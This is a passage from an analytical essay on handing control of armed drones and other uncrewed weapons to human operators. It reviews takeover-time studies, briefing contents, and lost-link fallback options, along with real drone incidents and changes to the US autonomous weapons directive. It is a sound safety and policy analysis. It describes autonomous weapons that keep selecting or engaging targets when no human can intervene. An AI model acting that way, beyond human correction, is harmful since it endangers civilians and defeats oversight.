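Tvaryanas (2006) reviewed the research for the US Air Force in *Human Factors Considerations in Migration of Unmanned Aircraft System (UAS) Operator Control*. He found no human factors studies specifically on transferring control of uncrewed aircraft, so he drew on related work, especially on air traffic control.

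In the most useful experiment Tvaryanas describes, Kidd and Kinkade measured how well air traffic controllers performed after taking over a position. Controllers did markedly worse in the first five minutes. The drop was about half as large if the incoming controller had first worked in parallel with the outgoing one, or had watched and listened beforehand. Tvaryanas does not report the sample size, but the experiment compared different ways of preparing for the same handover, which is not possible with accident records.

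A second air traffic study found that errors were most frequent in the first 15 minutes of a spell on duty, and that nearly half occurred in the first 30. The second figure is weak evidence if the spells were short. Errors spread evenly over a one-hour spell would put half in the first 30 minutes. Over a two-hour spell, the expected share would be a quarter, so "nearly half" would be worrying. Accidents caused by operators of the MQ-1 Predator also clustered fairly early in the duty period, according to an analysis that Tvaryanas cites.

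Fewer handovers would mean fewer of these bad first minutes, but operators can become slower and less attentive over longer spells. In a study of US Army drone crews, target detection and reaction times became significantly worse at night on flights of eight to ten hours, but not on three-hour flights. The crews still preferred longer rotations because they felt they got a better picture of the battle. Among Predator crews on eight-hour shifts, reaction times rose by between 7.1% and 17.8% over the shift, and 92% of the operators reported moderate to total boredom. An 18% increase would add less than a fifth of a second to a one-second reaction, which would rarely matter on its own. But the same crews also had more frequent lapses of attention, and a lapse could cause an operator to miss a takeover request.

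### Supervising several vehicles

An operator who supervises several vehicles is partly out of touch with each of them. In one experiment in Tvaryanas's review, operators supervising missiles that they could redirect in flight managed 8 to 12 effectively but performed worse with 16. In two others, air traffic controllers who were passively monitoring aircraft had significantly poorer situation awareness with 17 than with 11. Tvaryanas concluded that supervising more than 12 vehicles probably overloads an operator, even if the operator only has to give them new goals.

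That limit applies when everything is going well. A takeover absorbs the operator's attention, and another vehicle may need a person at the same time. The US Air Force tested a station from which one pilot and four sensor operators controlled four Predators. The feedback was that a fast-changing mission might require a second pilot.

An operator who supervises several vehicles may be busy with one when another needs help. Suppose each vehicle needs a person for five minutes every two hours, at random times, so that it has about a 4.2% chance of needing someone at any moment. If one operator supervises 12 vehicles, the chance that they are already busy with at least one of the other 11 when a vehicle requests help is 1 − (1 − 0.042)^11, or about 37%. With four vehicles, it is about 12%. The inputs are invented, and the calculation ignores queues, which would make the delays worse. But it suggests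 that an operator may be able to safely watch more vehicles than they can safely take over.

### Half an hour to change a crew

*Streamlining the Change-Over Protocol for the RPA Mission Intelligence Coordinator* (Machuca, 2012), a US Air Force master's thesis, estimates how long the crew member who handles communications and intelligence on Predators and Reapers takes to pass on a full picture to a replacement. The change-over has three phases. About half an hour beforehand, support staff brief the incoming crew on the mission, the weather and the rules of engagement. Each incoming crew member then gets a briefing from their outgoing counterpart at the control station, and decides when it is complete. Finally, when the new crew members are already in control of the aircraft, they agree among themselves who will do what, for example in an emergency.

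Machuca broke the process into pieces of information, asked serving crew members how long each took to convey, and ran a computer simulation 500 times. The simulated process took an average of 32.7 minutes. He then designed a version that removed most repetition and moved much of the material into written reports and shared displays. This version averaged 10.7 minutes.

These figures rest on crew members' estimates, and nobody timed real crews. The margin of error for the current process, about 16 seconds either way, mostly reflects the number of simulation runs and would be just as narrow if the estimates were badly wrong. Machuca also assumed that the shorter briefing would leave the receiver equally well informed. This assumption matters more than the timings, and he acknowledged that it needed testing. Still, experienced crew members thought that briefing the receiver on the situation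 took tens of minutes, which makes a takeover in ten seconds look very optimistic.

### Evidence from drivers

There is far more research on drivers. *Determinants of Take-Over Time from Automated Driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies of people who had to resume control of an automated car. The average takeover time was a little under three seconds. Drivers responded faster if the situation was urgent, if they had been through a takeover earlier in the same experiment, or if the request came as a sound or vibration and not just on a screen. They responded more slowly if they were using a handheld device or doing another task that required them to look away.

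These times measure how soon the driver responds. Merat, Jamson and colleagues (2014), in *Transition to Manual*, kept measuring after drivers in a simulator had resumed control, and found that they took about 35 to 40 seconds to steer steadily again. So a driver may have their hands on the wheel within three seconds and still steer unsteadily for another half minute. The longer figure measures only steering, so the driver's judgement may take a different amount of time to recover.

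Some of this should carry over to weapon operators, who will probably also notice a sound sooner than a message on a screen and respond more slowly when busy. But a driver is sitting in the vehicle and can see most of what matters by looking up. A remote operator sees the scene through a camera, with a delay, and cannot tell by looking at a truck why somebody approved an attack on it. Driving is also a familiar skill, whereas deciding whether to attack depends on the particular target, the orders and the people nearby. The driving figures are therefore better read as a minimum for weapon operators than as an estimate.

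Doing nothing may be less harmful for a weapon operator than for a driver. A driver who does nothing usually crashes, while an operator whose weapon needs a person's consent to fire only loses the target. That advantage disappears if the weapon will fire unless someone stops it.

Some recent research on automated vehicles challenges the idea that a person should be the backup at all. In *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability*, Brettin, Salem and colleagues (2026) consider an automated car that reaches a construction site it cannot handle and calls a remote operator. If the connection degrades, the operator cannot drive the car properly, and the car is still in a place its software was not designed for. The researchers argue that remote operation should be limited to situations where the vehicle can still bring itself to a minimal-risk condition.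 The same applies to a weapon that calls an operator because its software cannot tell whether a truck is military. If the operator does not answer, the software still cannot identify the truck, so it should not fall back on its best guess.

Shinde, Hajieghrary and colleagues (2026), in *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles*, point out that the main safety standard for the electronics in road vehicles assumes an attentive driver who reacts in time. For driverless vehicles, they propose measuring separately how long the system takes to detect a fault, start its fallback and reach a minimal-risk condition, and comparing the result with a deadline. They would also rate a system on the lower end of the statistical range for its success rate rather than the raw rate. Neither of these 2026 papers measures human takeovers, but rating success rates this way would be useful for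 testing them. With a true failure rate of almost 14%, a trial of 20 operators would still show 20 successful takeovers one time in 20.

### When the window closes first

Suppose an unsupervised armed drone has been following the truck from the earlier example. Its software's confidence in the target identification drops, and it alerts an operator to take over. The truck will reach the market in 45 seconds, after which an attack would endanger civilians. The three-second response time is typical of drivers, and the other times are invented.

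| Time after request | What happens |
|---|---|
| 3 seconds | The operator accepts, and the log shows that they have control |
| 15 seconds | They find the truck on the camera and the map |
| 45 seconds | The truck reaches the market and the window closes |
| 60 seconds | They understand who approved the target and why |
| 90 seconds | They have checked the surroundings and can make a sound judgement |

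This takeover would pass a test that measured only the first response. The operator had control for 42 of the 45 seconds and could have fired for most of that time, but could not judge whether to fire until 45 seconds after the window closed.

If the weapon needs consent and the operator waits, the attack does not happen. But the operator may feel rushed and consent at 30 seconds because the truck looks right. If the weapon is set to fire at the last safe moment unless somebody objects, it fires at 45 seconds while the operator is still reading. The log would then show that a person was in control, even though nobody had properly considered the attack.

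A window is most misleading when it gives the operator enough time to respond but not enough to make a sound judgement. Nobody could claim that an operator made the decision in two seconds, but with 45 seconds it looks as if they did. Designers should therefore compare the window with the time a sound judgement takes. If that is 90 seconds and the window is 45, the operator needs at least 45 seconds of additional warning, or the system should hold fire.

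### What the receiving operator must be told

The right briefing depends on the receiver's job. Drury, Riek and Rackliffe, who observed and interviewed drone operators, worked out separately what situation awareness means for the operator, for air traffic controllers and for the pilots of nearby crewed aircraft. For someone taking over an armed system, the briefing should cover at least the following:

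- Position, including course, altitude or depth, and the route the system will follow next.
- Fuel or battery, expressed as the time left before the system has to turn back.
- Weapon state: what is loaded, what is armed and what has already been fired.
- Active permissions, including who gave them, where they apply and when they expire.
- Targets already selected, with the evidence for each and the conditions for calling off the attack.
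- Decisions the machine has made, including targets it rejected and changes it made to the plan.

Machuca's proposed displays cover the first few items well. One would show an outline of the aircraft with its weapons in place and shade each weapon after release, so a new crew member could see at a glance what was left. The crews he studied made their own decisions about targets, so their briefings had little reason to cover decisions made by a machine.

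The last two items matter most because the operator is least likely to discover an error in them. A wrong position will probably conflict with the map, and the station shows the fuel level continuously. But suppose the previous operator approved an attack on a truck carrying rockets, which then drove behind some buildings, and the software lost it for four minutes. When a similar truck came out, the software matched it to the first and put the same box around it on the screen. The receiving operator hears the correct position, fuel level, weapon state and permissions, hears that the target is an approved truck, and sees a truck in a box. They have no reason to check whether it is the same truck, because the briefing didn't mention that the software had matched one to the other.

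A machine's decision not to attack can be just as important. If the software dropped a target because an ambulance had parked behind it, a new operator who sees no record of that decision may select the target again. The checklist by Stumborg and colleagues includes a question about whether people learn of decisions that the machine made in an earlier phase and for which they are now accountable. People cannot correct a decision they don't know about, whether or not it is fair to hold them responsible for it.

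This also fits Bainbridge's description of what an experienced operator remembers. If experienced operators remember mainly predictions and decisions, a briefing of current readings leaves out most of what they remember.

### Earlier warnings and gradual takeovers

Giving people time to prepare has the best support of any remedy, because watching before taking over roughly halved the performance loss in Kidd and Kinkade's experiment. Some loss remained, so the receiver should avoid major decisions for the first few minutes if possible. Software can also warn early of predictable problems, such as low fuel or the edge of the permitted area, but it can give little warning of a sudden camera failure.

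When there is no warning, the system may be able to give the operator time by holding fire and circling. Bainbridge argued that an operator in an industrial plant can handle a failure manually if the process can safely run for several minutes while they work out what is wrong. A failure that does its damage within seconds needs a reliable automatic response, and if none is possible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she thought nobody should build the plant. For a weapon that has not yet fired, the automatic response can often be not to fire, but a missile already in flight has fewer options.

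A takeover can also happen in stages. The operator might first watch the video, then point the camera, and only then receive the ability to fire. In automated driving, an operator can similarly advise a vehicle that continues to drive itself. Kidd and Kinkade's result supports the watching stage, but none of the studies above tested whether handing over functions one at a time leads to better decisions about using force. A staged takeover also creates a period in which two controllers share the system, so each stage needs a rule about who has engagement authority.

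### Taking back only the use of force

An operator could instead take over decisions about firing and leave the machine to navigate. The argument for this is that people do badly when they combine the two jobs. Tvaryanas describes a study of a prototype drone station in which Barnes and Matz had one operator both control the vehicle and search for targets. Operators became absorbed in the targets, and their vehicle control and situation awareness suffered. Other experiments found that performance fell substantially when one person controlled both the vehicle and the camera. Puscas cites studies of reconnaissance drones in which operators wanted to "fly the camera" and leave the details of flying to the system.

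All of this evidence is indirect, because the studies mainly show that searching for targets distracts people from controlling the vehicle. They did not test whether an operator makes better decisions about an attack when software does the flying. Flying and attack decisions are also hard to separate completely, because the route determines what the camera can see, how far away the target is and which people are near the line of fire. If the aircraft turns at the wrong moment, the operator may lose sight of the target just before firing. Operators need to see the planned route and be able to tell the aircraft to hold its position or keep circling, even if they never steer it.

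Partial takeover would work best if the operator needed the full briefing to allow an attack but almost no situation awareness to stop one, because they may have only a vague sense that something is wrong. In the timeline above, the operator could block the attack at three seconds but could not authorise it until they had reviewed the target's history. Some legitimate targets would escape as a result, and in a defensive system an unnecessary block could lead to deaths.

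### Readiness checks and rehearsal

Machuca's crews let the receiver decide when the briefing is complete, which is a simple readiness check. It stops the outgoing crew from leaving too early, but relies on the receiver to know what they have missed. Tired people may be particularly bad at this, and Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that nearly half the Predator crew members surveyed in December 2006 met a diagnostic threshold for daily sleepiness.

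A better check would ask the receiver a few questions with definite answers, such as which targets are approved, when the approval expires, and what the machine has changed since someone last looked. A wrong answer would keep the weapon from firing, but the operator could still call off an attack. Researchers already use similar questions to measure situation awareness in experiments. There is no evidence here that such a check prevents bad attacks, and it would soon become a formality if the questions were always the same.

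Rehearsal has somewhat better support. In the driving studies, people took over faster, though not necessarily better, if they had already done it once in the experiment. Tvaryanas also cites research in which crews generally needed to fly four 40-minute simulated drone missions together before their performance levelled off, whereas the two sides of a handover may work together for only a few minutes.

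He suggests training specialist teams to take over in emergencies, as the US space programme has done. Such a team would know the emergency procedures better than an ordinary crew, but less about the mission in progress. It might therefore be more useful for handling an engine failure than for deciding about a doubtful target, where the crew's knowledge of the last hour matters more.

Bainbridge recommended letting operators run the process by hand briefly in each shift, or practise in a simulator if that was impractical. Nobody can simulate an unforeseen fault, so she wanted training for extreme situations to teach general strategies, not specific responses. Training for weapon operators should include exercises in which the machine has selected the wrong target but the displays all look normal. She also expected operators of the most reliable systems to need the most training, because they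 would have the fewest real takeovers to learn from.

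## What an armed system should do when no operator is available

Sometimes no operator can take over. The control link may have failed, or the only operator on duty may be busy with another aircraft. The system still has to do something in the meantime, because an aircraft that receives no new instructions keeps flying on its last heading.

The usual aim is a minimal-risk condition, a term that comes from automated driving and needs some adjustment before it suits an armed aircraft.

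### Why stopping is not enough

The SAE J3016 standard defines the vocabulary of automated driving. Brettin and colleagues quote its definition of a minimal-risk condition as "a stable, stopped condition" to which a user or the driving system may bring the vehicle to reduce the risk of a crash. This is a reasonable goal for a car, because a parked car has no speed to do damage with and will stay where it is.

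An aeroplane can't stop in the air, and a helicopter can hover only until its fuel runs out. A submarine that stops its motor may sink below the depth its hull can withstand, or float up into the path of a ship. An armed ground vehicle can stop easily, but its missiles are still just as dangerous, and anyone can walk up to it.

Stopping can be the wrong response even for a car. In earlier work, several of the same researchers simulated a remotely driven car that loses its connection on a city road and brakes in a straight line with another vehicle behind it. They varied how hard the car braked and how quickly the following driver reacted, and concluded that straight-line braking could be considered unsafe. They also argue that a car that brakes without assessing its surroundings has not performed a minimal-risk manoeuvre, even if it happens to stop somewhere harmless.

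For weapons, the condition is better defined by the remaining risk than by whether the system is moving. An aircraft circling over empty sea with its weapons disabled might meet it for the next hour, but not once its fuel runs low.

### The least risky option may still be too risky

A minimal-risk condition only has to be the least risky one available, so it may still be too risky to count as a safe state, which requires acceptable risk. If an armed drone loses its engine over a city and the emptiest place within gliding range is a park, heading for the park is the least risky option, but it still isn't safe. The Reaper that crashed in August 2025 was in a similar position, and by the time it lost its link, no preset plan could have made it safe.

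The lowest-risk fallback available may still be dangerous. If its risk is unacceptable along part of a route, better fallback software may not help, and the commander approving the mission may have to change the route. A recovery crew that reads "minimal-risk condition reached" as "safe" might also walk up to an armed missile.

The US Department of Defense's 2021 safety guide defines "safe" in two inconsistent ways. The main text ties safety to the system's mode and surroundings, but the glossary requires that the system can do "no harm to humans, or other entities", which no armed aircraft in flight could satisfy. Under the first, more useful definition, a system that loses its link during an attack and abandons the attack has changed mode, so leaving its weapons armed is no longer safe even though the weapons themselves have not changed.

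### A preset response to failure

Under the guide's design safety precept 11 (DSP-11), a system should move to a preset safe state and mode after any failure that matters for safety, including the unexpected loss or corruption of its link. The preset can come from the design, the operator's inputs for the mission, or both. It should account for the system's location, damage, remaining power and latest orders. The precept is meant to make engineers work through the failures beforehand.

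The system also has to distinguish a planned loss of contact from an unexpected one. A submarine loses radio contact every time it dives, and it would be useless if it abandoned its mission each time. Under a related precept, the system reverts to a safe state after a set period without contact, while the control station alerts the operator immediately. The Department does not suggest how long the period should be. If it is too short, brief signal losses will end missions, while a longer period risks leaving an aircraft flying with nobody in control, covering five kilometres a minute at 300 km/h.

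The Department's examples include a drone that would keep flying out of range because nobody had programmed a return point. In another example, a drone boat's steering cable snapped and the boat entered its preset safe state, as designed, which left it spinning until it ran out of fuel. The Department suggests that a remote shut-off switch might have been a better design.

Shinde and colleagues, writing about driverless vehicles, distinguish the fallback that a design is supposed to provide from the one that is achievable in a particular scene, where the hard shoulder may be blocked or the vehicle's position uncertain. They want any claim about a fallback to specify the fault, the conditions, the deadline and the stopping place. By that standard, "the aircraft returns to base if it loses its link" is incomplete. A more testable claim would be "the aircraft returns to base from up to 100 kilometres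 away, with at least 40 minutes of fuel and working satellite navigation".

### The options

In their checklist, Stumborg and colleagues ask whether a system that has lost contact can continue its last task if that is safest, hold its course or circle, return to base, call for instructions on an emergency channel that may not be secure, or destroy itself. They also ask whether the system can be barred from choosing new targets. People should have set the criteria for each of these beforehand. The table covers the main responses other than fighting on.

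| Response | When it fits | What must still work | How it can cause harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold position | The link may soon return and there is fuel to spare | Engine, steering, navigation | Uses up the fuel needed to get home |
| Return to base | The link is still down when the wait ends | The same, plus a current route | Follows an outdated route, or brings armed weapons to a crowded base |
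| Go to another recovery point | The base is out of reach or under attack | The same, plus a current list of places | Arrives where nobody can guard it |
| Land or stop | The engine is failing or fuel is low | Steering, and some way to avoid people | Hits someone, or leaves the system to be captured |
| Disarm | The system has abandoned its attack | Weapon circuits, and a sensor that confirms the result | Reports that a weapon is safe when it is not |
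| Destroy itself | Every other response would be worse | A charge or engine cut-off, and a reliable position | Drops debris and perhaps live weapons on people |

A fault that cuts the link can also disable the fallback. The third column is easy to neglect because link loss sounds like a problem with the radio alone. On 22 June 2015, a fuel leak on an MQ-1B Predator caught fire. According to US Air Force investigators, the fire damaged the electrical system, the data link and the flight controls, and eventually the engine failed completely, so the aircraft could not fly its emergency route. A designer who treats link loss and fallback failure as independent will overestimate how often the fallback works.

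Sometimes nobody learns whether the fallback worked. In April 2009, a Predator carrying a Hellfire missile stopped sending data to its control station and never came back. The US Air Force recovered the wreckage the next day, downwind of its last reported position. In September 2017, another Predator lost its link. Air Force investigators could not determine why, and the wreckage was still missing when they finished.

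Alternative recovery points matter most on long missions, which may take a system too far to return home safely. The Department of Defense recommends choosing points along the route beforehand, including some where the system could crash or destroy itself without hurting anyone. The operator should be able to change these points during the mission, and the choice of point should depend on remaining fuel.

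A lost-link response that works at altitude can be unsafe on a runway. Air Combat Command's *MQ-9A ACCIDENT INVESTIGATION REPORT RELEASED* (2021) describes a Reaper that had just landed in Kuwait when another crew tried to launch a second Reaper on the same radio frequency. The first aircraft lost its uplink and began an uncontrolled left turn, and its built-in link-loss procedure started to act on the engine while the aircraft was still rolling. The aircraft left the runway and suffered catastrophic damage. The plan needs a separate entry for the landing roll, when the aircraft can't circle and has no time to wait for the link to return.

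Disarming is the only response in the table that a system can combine with any of the others. For example, a drone can make its weapons safe and then fly home. The Department wants the weapons to be identifiably safe on recovery, since a system may return with unused, possibly armed weapons or with one that failed to release. If the status sensor is broken, the ground crew should assume the weapons are armed.

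An armed aircraft can destroy itself without an explosion by shutting down its engine. On 22 February 2009, an electrical failure near Balad in Iraq left a Predator unable to communicate or accept commands. According to Air Combat Command's *Officials release MQ-1B Predator accident report* (2009), the aircraft automatically began a flight termination routine that shut down its engine, and it crashed without injuring anyone. Shutting down the engine stops an aircraft from straying into another country, but may leave its weapons and secret equipment largely intact.

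The Department also recommends that a system alert its operator before it destroys itself, and that its self-destruction cause no collateral damage and leave no unexploded weapons. But a system that has lost its link cannot reliably alert anyone, and nobody can cancel a mistake. Self-destruction after link loss therefore needs stricter preset conditions than self-destruction on command.

### Three aircraft that did not turn back

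On 2 August 2010, the US Navy lost contact with an MQ-8B Fire Scout, an uncrewed helicopter, about 75 minutes into a test flight from Patuxent River in Maryland. According to FlightGlobal (2010), the Navy had programmed it to return to base if it lost contact, but it veered northwest, away from the base. It flew 23 miles and entered restricted airspace around Washington. A Navy spokesman, quoted in CBS News' *Unmanned Aircraft Flies into Restricted Airspace*, said it was about 40 miles from the city. The operators then switched to another control station, restored the link and landed the helicopter.

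The Navy blamed a "software anomaly". The Register's *ROBOT KILL-CHOPPER GOES ROGUE above Washington DC!* (2010), drawing on Aviation Week, reports that a command apparently reached the helicopter just as it was about to start its link-loss routine and made it abandon the routine. If that is right, a command that arrives just before a fallback starts can prevent it from running. Although the fallback failed to steer the helicopter, the aircraft did signal lost communications to air traffic control, and the Navy stayed in touch with the aviation authorities.

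A similar problem had occurred a year earlier. The US Air Force's *Reaper crashes in Afghanistan* states that the service lost positive control of an MQ-9 on a combat mission on 13 September 2009. The aircraft was on course to leave Afghan airspace, so a crewed US aircraft brought it down with a missile in a remote area. No civilian injuries were reported. An Air Force spokesman, quoted in Smithsonian magazine's *Robot airplane goes AWOL, gets shot down*, said the order came only after crews had exhausted all options for regaining control.

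Later accounts disagree about whether the ground operators regained control before the crash. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *F-15E Helped Bring Down Errant MQ-9* (2010), summarising a New York Times report on leaked documents, describes an armed Reaper heading for Tajikistan. An F-15E fighter knocked out its engine with a Sidewinder missile, and the Reaper's controller, who had regained control at the last minute, steered it into a mountainside. The Register reported that the operators had failed to regain control and that the aircraft had failed to follow its safety protocols. The Air Force's initial statement gives no cause. The version from the leaked documents is more detailed, though it too is second-hand. In both versions, the fallback that mattered was a crewed fighter that happened to be within reach.

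The third case is the least certain. In early October 2024, a Russian S-70 Okhotnik, a stealth drone weighing more than 20 tonnes, came down near Kostyantynivka in eastern Ukraine. According to RAND's *Putin's Drone Strategy Shows the Cracks in Russia's War Machine* (2024), it flew uncontrolled into Ukrainian territory before Russia shot it down. In Jennings's *Ukraine conflict*, published by the defence publisher Janes, unnamed Russian officials blamed a malfunction on a test flight and said the accompanying aircraft had shot it down for safety. But photographs of the wreckage showed munitions, which suggested a combat mission. Analysts cited in the BBC's *Mystery of Russia's secret weapon downed in Ukraine* thought the Russians had probably lost control of it, possibly because of Ukrainian jamming. Neither government had commented officially.

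If shooting down the drone was meant to keep it out of enemy hands, it only partly succeeded. Ukrainian investigators quickly reached the wreckage, though a wreck presumably reveals less than an intact aircraft. Shooting it down also put people underneath at risk. A Ukrainian official quoted by RBC-Ukraine said that debris had damaged several private homes, without casualties.

The aircraft's own fallback did not end the flight in any of these cases. A second control station ended one flight, and a fighter apparently ended each of the other two. These cases are not typical, since The Register notes that such losses of contact are routine and seldom have serious consequences. But a commander planning a flight near a border should know whether a second station or an interceptor is available, and how long either would take to act.

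### Keeping the plan current

The operator normally loads a link-loss plan before take-off and updates it by radio during the flight. After the link fails, the aircraft has only the last plan it received, which is why the 2017 Reaper flew the previous crew's route.

A plan can also become outdated without anyone making a mistake. As the aircraft burns fuel, a recovery point that was within reach at noon may be out of reach by two. The wind may change, troops may move into the empty valley chosen for a crash, or the enemy may shell the runway. Onboard software can handle some of these changes, for example by recalculating every minute which recovery points the aircraft can still reach, but it cannot detect that a field hospital has opened beside one of them.

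The operator should review the plan whenever something on the ground changes, and also at fixed intervals in case a change goes unnoticed. The operator should treat an update as complete only after the aircraft has sent back the route it received and the operator has compared it with the route sent. Loading conditions instead of a single destination also helps, for example "go home if there are at least 35 minutes of fuel, and otherwise go to the eastern airstrip".

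An expiry time would stop an aircraft from following a six-hour-old plan, but the aircraft would still need something to do when the plan expired. It should then switch to a simpler plan that depends less on recent information, such as disabling its weapons and heading for a stretch of open sea.

### When the link comes back

An operator does not regain positive control as soon as the link returns. The signal may last only two seconds or come from the wrong station, and the aircraft may have changed course, used most of its fuel or suffered damage since anyone last saw its data. The Department of Defense recommends treating a system as unsafe until someone has verified its state, and explicitly includes systems that have been out of contact.

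In one of the Department's examples, a drone with its weapons energised receives an order to fire just before the link fails, and its link-loss plan is to return to base. If communications return, the Department wants the aircraft and weapons to default to "the planned or expected state". That could mean the return flight, but someone could also argue that it means the attack. It should mean the return flight, with the order to fire cancelled, because the target may have moved and the operator who gave the order may have changed their mind.

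Queued messages can cause the same problem. If the operator sends "fire" during the outage and the network keeps trying to deliver it, the order could reach the aircraft ten minutes late. The Department recommends considering limits on how long an undelivered message remains valid and how many such messages count. An order to fire should probably expire within seconds, but an order to cease fire should never expire, since the worst a late one can do is stop an attack unnecessarily.

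The aircraft should therefore stay in its fallback until an authorised operator deliberately ends it. Stumborg and colleagues ask whether the operator can verify that they have re-established command and control, so that the system does not continue its failsafe routine unnecessarily. The Fire Scout apparently had the opposite problem, because a single command cancelled a routine it still needed. A sensible sequence would be for the aircraft to confirm who is calling, send them its position, fuel, damage and weapon status, and wait for a specific instruction to leave the fallback.

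These checks take time that the operator may not have if, for example, the aircraft is about to hit a hillside. An authenticated operator could therefore regain steering at once, while the weapons stay disabled until the operator has completed the remaining checks and somebody with engagement authority has renewed any permission to attack.

### Forty minutes of fuel near a border

Suppose an armed drone loses its link over open country on its own side of a border, 8 kilometres from a country that is unfriendly but not in the war. The drone flies at 180 km/h and has fuel for 40 minutes. Its base is 25 minutes away, and an unguarded airstrip is 12 minutes away. All the figures are invented.

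The drone should always disable its weapons first. It can then circle for 10 minutes while it waits for the link to return, which leaves enough time to fly home and 5 minutes to land. But a wind of 30 km/h blowing towards the border would lengthen the trip home to 30 minutes and cut the wait to 5. If jamming has also blocked satellite navigation and the drone is circling by compass and airspeed alone, the same wind would carry it over the border in 16 minutes.

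If the link stays down, a planner might rate the remaining options like this:

| Option | Civilians | Own forces | Escalation | Capture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Return home | Low | Medium | Low | Low |
| Go to the airstrip | Medium | Low | Low | Medium |
| Destroy itself | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Circle until the fuel runs out | Medium | Low | High | High |

Returning to base puts the drone's own side at some risk, because an armed aircraft that nobody has checked will arrive at a busy base. If it lands at the airstrip, nobody will be there to keep local people or looters away from the missiles. Self-destruction scatters debris, and an explosion so close to the border might look like an attack. Circling until the fuel runs out is the worst option, because the drone could come down on the wrong side of the border.

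One way to rank the options is to prefer the one with the fewest high ratings and, if there is a tie, the one with the fewest medium ratings. This avoids having to add up harms that have no common unit. The ranking then depends heavily on where the drone is when the link fails:

| Location | First choice | Second | Third | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own side, base 25 minutes away | Return home | Airstrip | Destroy itself | Circle |
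| Own side, base 42 minutes away | Airstrip | Destroy itself | Return home | Circle |
| Over open, enemy-held ground, with satellite navigation jammed | Destroy itself | Circle | Return home and airstrip (equal) | |

In the second case, going home drops to third place because the drone would run out of fuel on the way, perhaps over the suburbs around the base, which makes the risk to civilians high. In the third case, escalation matters little because the two sides are already fighting, but capture matters a great deal. A drone that cannot navigate may never find its own lines, and if it does, it might come down among its own troops. Self-destruction is the only option without a high rating.

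If the drone in the third case were a few kilometres away, over a town, self-destruction would carry a high risk to civilians. The rule would still rank it first, because it would have one high and one medium rating, whereas trying to get home would have one high and two mediums. To avoid capture, the armed drone would come down on the town, because the rule gives a high risk of losing a secret the same weight as a high risk of killing people. A better rule would first discard every option with a high risk to civilians, as long as at least one other option remained. The drone would then leave the town and try to get home, even though the enemy might well capture it. The planner has to set that priority before take-off, since nobody will be able to add it once the link is lost.

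## Whether a weapon that has lost contact may go on fighting

A drone that disarms itself whenever its link fails is safer for the people below it, but an enemy who can jam the link can easily disarm it. If jamming is common, the weapons of a force that follows this rule may rarely finish an attack. The alternative is to let the weapon go on fighting, which gives it the most independence when nobody can correct it.

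Another drawback of the second option is that an enemy who cuts the link decides when the weapon may choose its own targets. The enemy might do this while the weapon is above troops of the force that launched it, or above a town where a bad strike would turn opinion against that force.

For a weapon that has lost contact, "go on fighting" can mean either finishing an attack that a person has already ordered or looking for something new to attack. US policy has relied on this distinction since 2012.

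### One sentence about lost links

The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), better known as Directive 3000.09, addressed this in one sentence, which covered semi-autonomous weapons "onboard or integrated with unmanned platforms". Designers had to ensure that, if communications were degraded or lost, such a weapon would not "autonomously select and engage individual targets or specific target groups" other than those "previously selected by an authorized human operator".

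A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets that an operator has selected, though its software may find and track possible targets, time the shot and steer the weapon after launch. The rule therefore allowed a drone that had lost its link to finish attacking a target already selected by an operator, and did not require it to return to base. The rule also applied when the link was degraded but not lost.

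The rule did not cover crewed aircraft or ships, or autonomous weapons, which choose their own targets whether or not they have a link. It was part of a list of uses that could go through ordinary procurement. Anything outside the list was not banned, but it needed approval from three senior officials before development and again before fielding. A drone designed to keep hunting for targets after it lost its link could therefore have entered service if all three agreed.

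The same list included autonomous weapons that defend crewed bases and vehicles against sudden or mass attacks while a person supervises. The Department barred these weapons from selecting people as targets but set no condition for a lost link. That was reasonable if the supervisor was on the same ship as the gun, because there was little between them that an enemy could jam.

### The sentence disappears

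The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) replaced the 2012 directive and dropped the sentence. In its announcement, the Department of Defense stated that the core of the directive "remains unchanged". The main differences that matter for a weapon without a link are these:

| Subject | 2012 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Lost or degraded link | Semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms must not choose new targets | No separate rule, but degraded communications and jamming count as possible causes of failure |
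| Semi-autonomous weapons without senior review | Allowed, subject to the lost-link rule | Allowed if no mode is intended to be autonomous |
| Limits on an engagement | Time | Time, area and other relevant constraints |
| Supervised defence without senior review | Crewed bases and platforms | Also defences located away from the base, and defence of uncrewed vehicles and vessels |

Much of the old rule still applies indirectly. A drone designed to hunt for targets on its own after losing its link would have an autonomous mode, so it would need senior review, as it would have in 2012.

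But the old sentence required engineers to prevent a particular failure, whereas the new test depends on what the weapon is intended to do. If a drone loses its link while following a truck that an operator selected, and its tracking software locks onto a different truck, the drone still counts as semi-autonomous because nobody intended the switch. Designers still have a general duty to minimise failures that lead to unintended attacks, but there is no longer a specific rule about this one.

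The new limit on area is an improvement. If a weapon cannot complete an engagement within the time, area and other constraints that its commander intended, it must stop or get further input from an operator. A weapon that has lost contact cannot get that input, so it may carry on only if it can complete the engagement within those constraints.

The wider exemption for supervised weapons is more worrying. The analyst Zachary Kallenborn told Breaking Defense that the exemption made an armed robot dog easier to develop, because a system that defends an uncrewed vehicle against equipment no longer needs senior review. The supervisor of such a system may be many kilometres away and depend entirely on a link. If the link fails, the weapon can still select targets, but nobody can stop it. The Department of Defense classes a weapon as supervised if its design lets operators intervene, so a weapon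 apparently keeps the exemption even when they cannot intervene.

AP's *Trump Calls for Military to Accelerate Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that a presidential memo of 5 June requires an updated directive on autonomous weapons and calls for AI systems that "respect the chain of command". Edwards (2026) reports in *Trump Issues AI National Security Directive* that the policy also requires systems to be "steerable and controllable". Seven weeks after the memo, Tan (2026) was still arguing for updating the definitions in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*.

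The Department has already revised its separate doctrine on choosing targets. Bloomberg News' *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* describes a version approved in April 2026 that envisages AI starting actions while people monitor it, and suggests that future wars may require "completely autonomous systems". A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that the Department's AI does not autonomously select or strike targets. If that changes, the lost-link rule will matter more than it did in 2012, since people cannot monitor a weapon that has lost contact. The update would be a good time to restore the rule and extend it to supervised weapons.

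### Stricter advice, and a looser British rule

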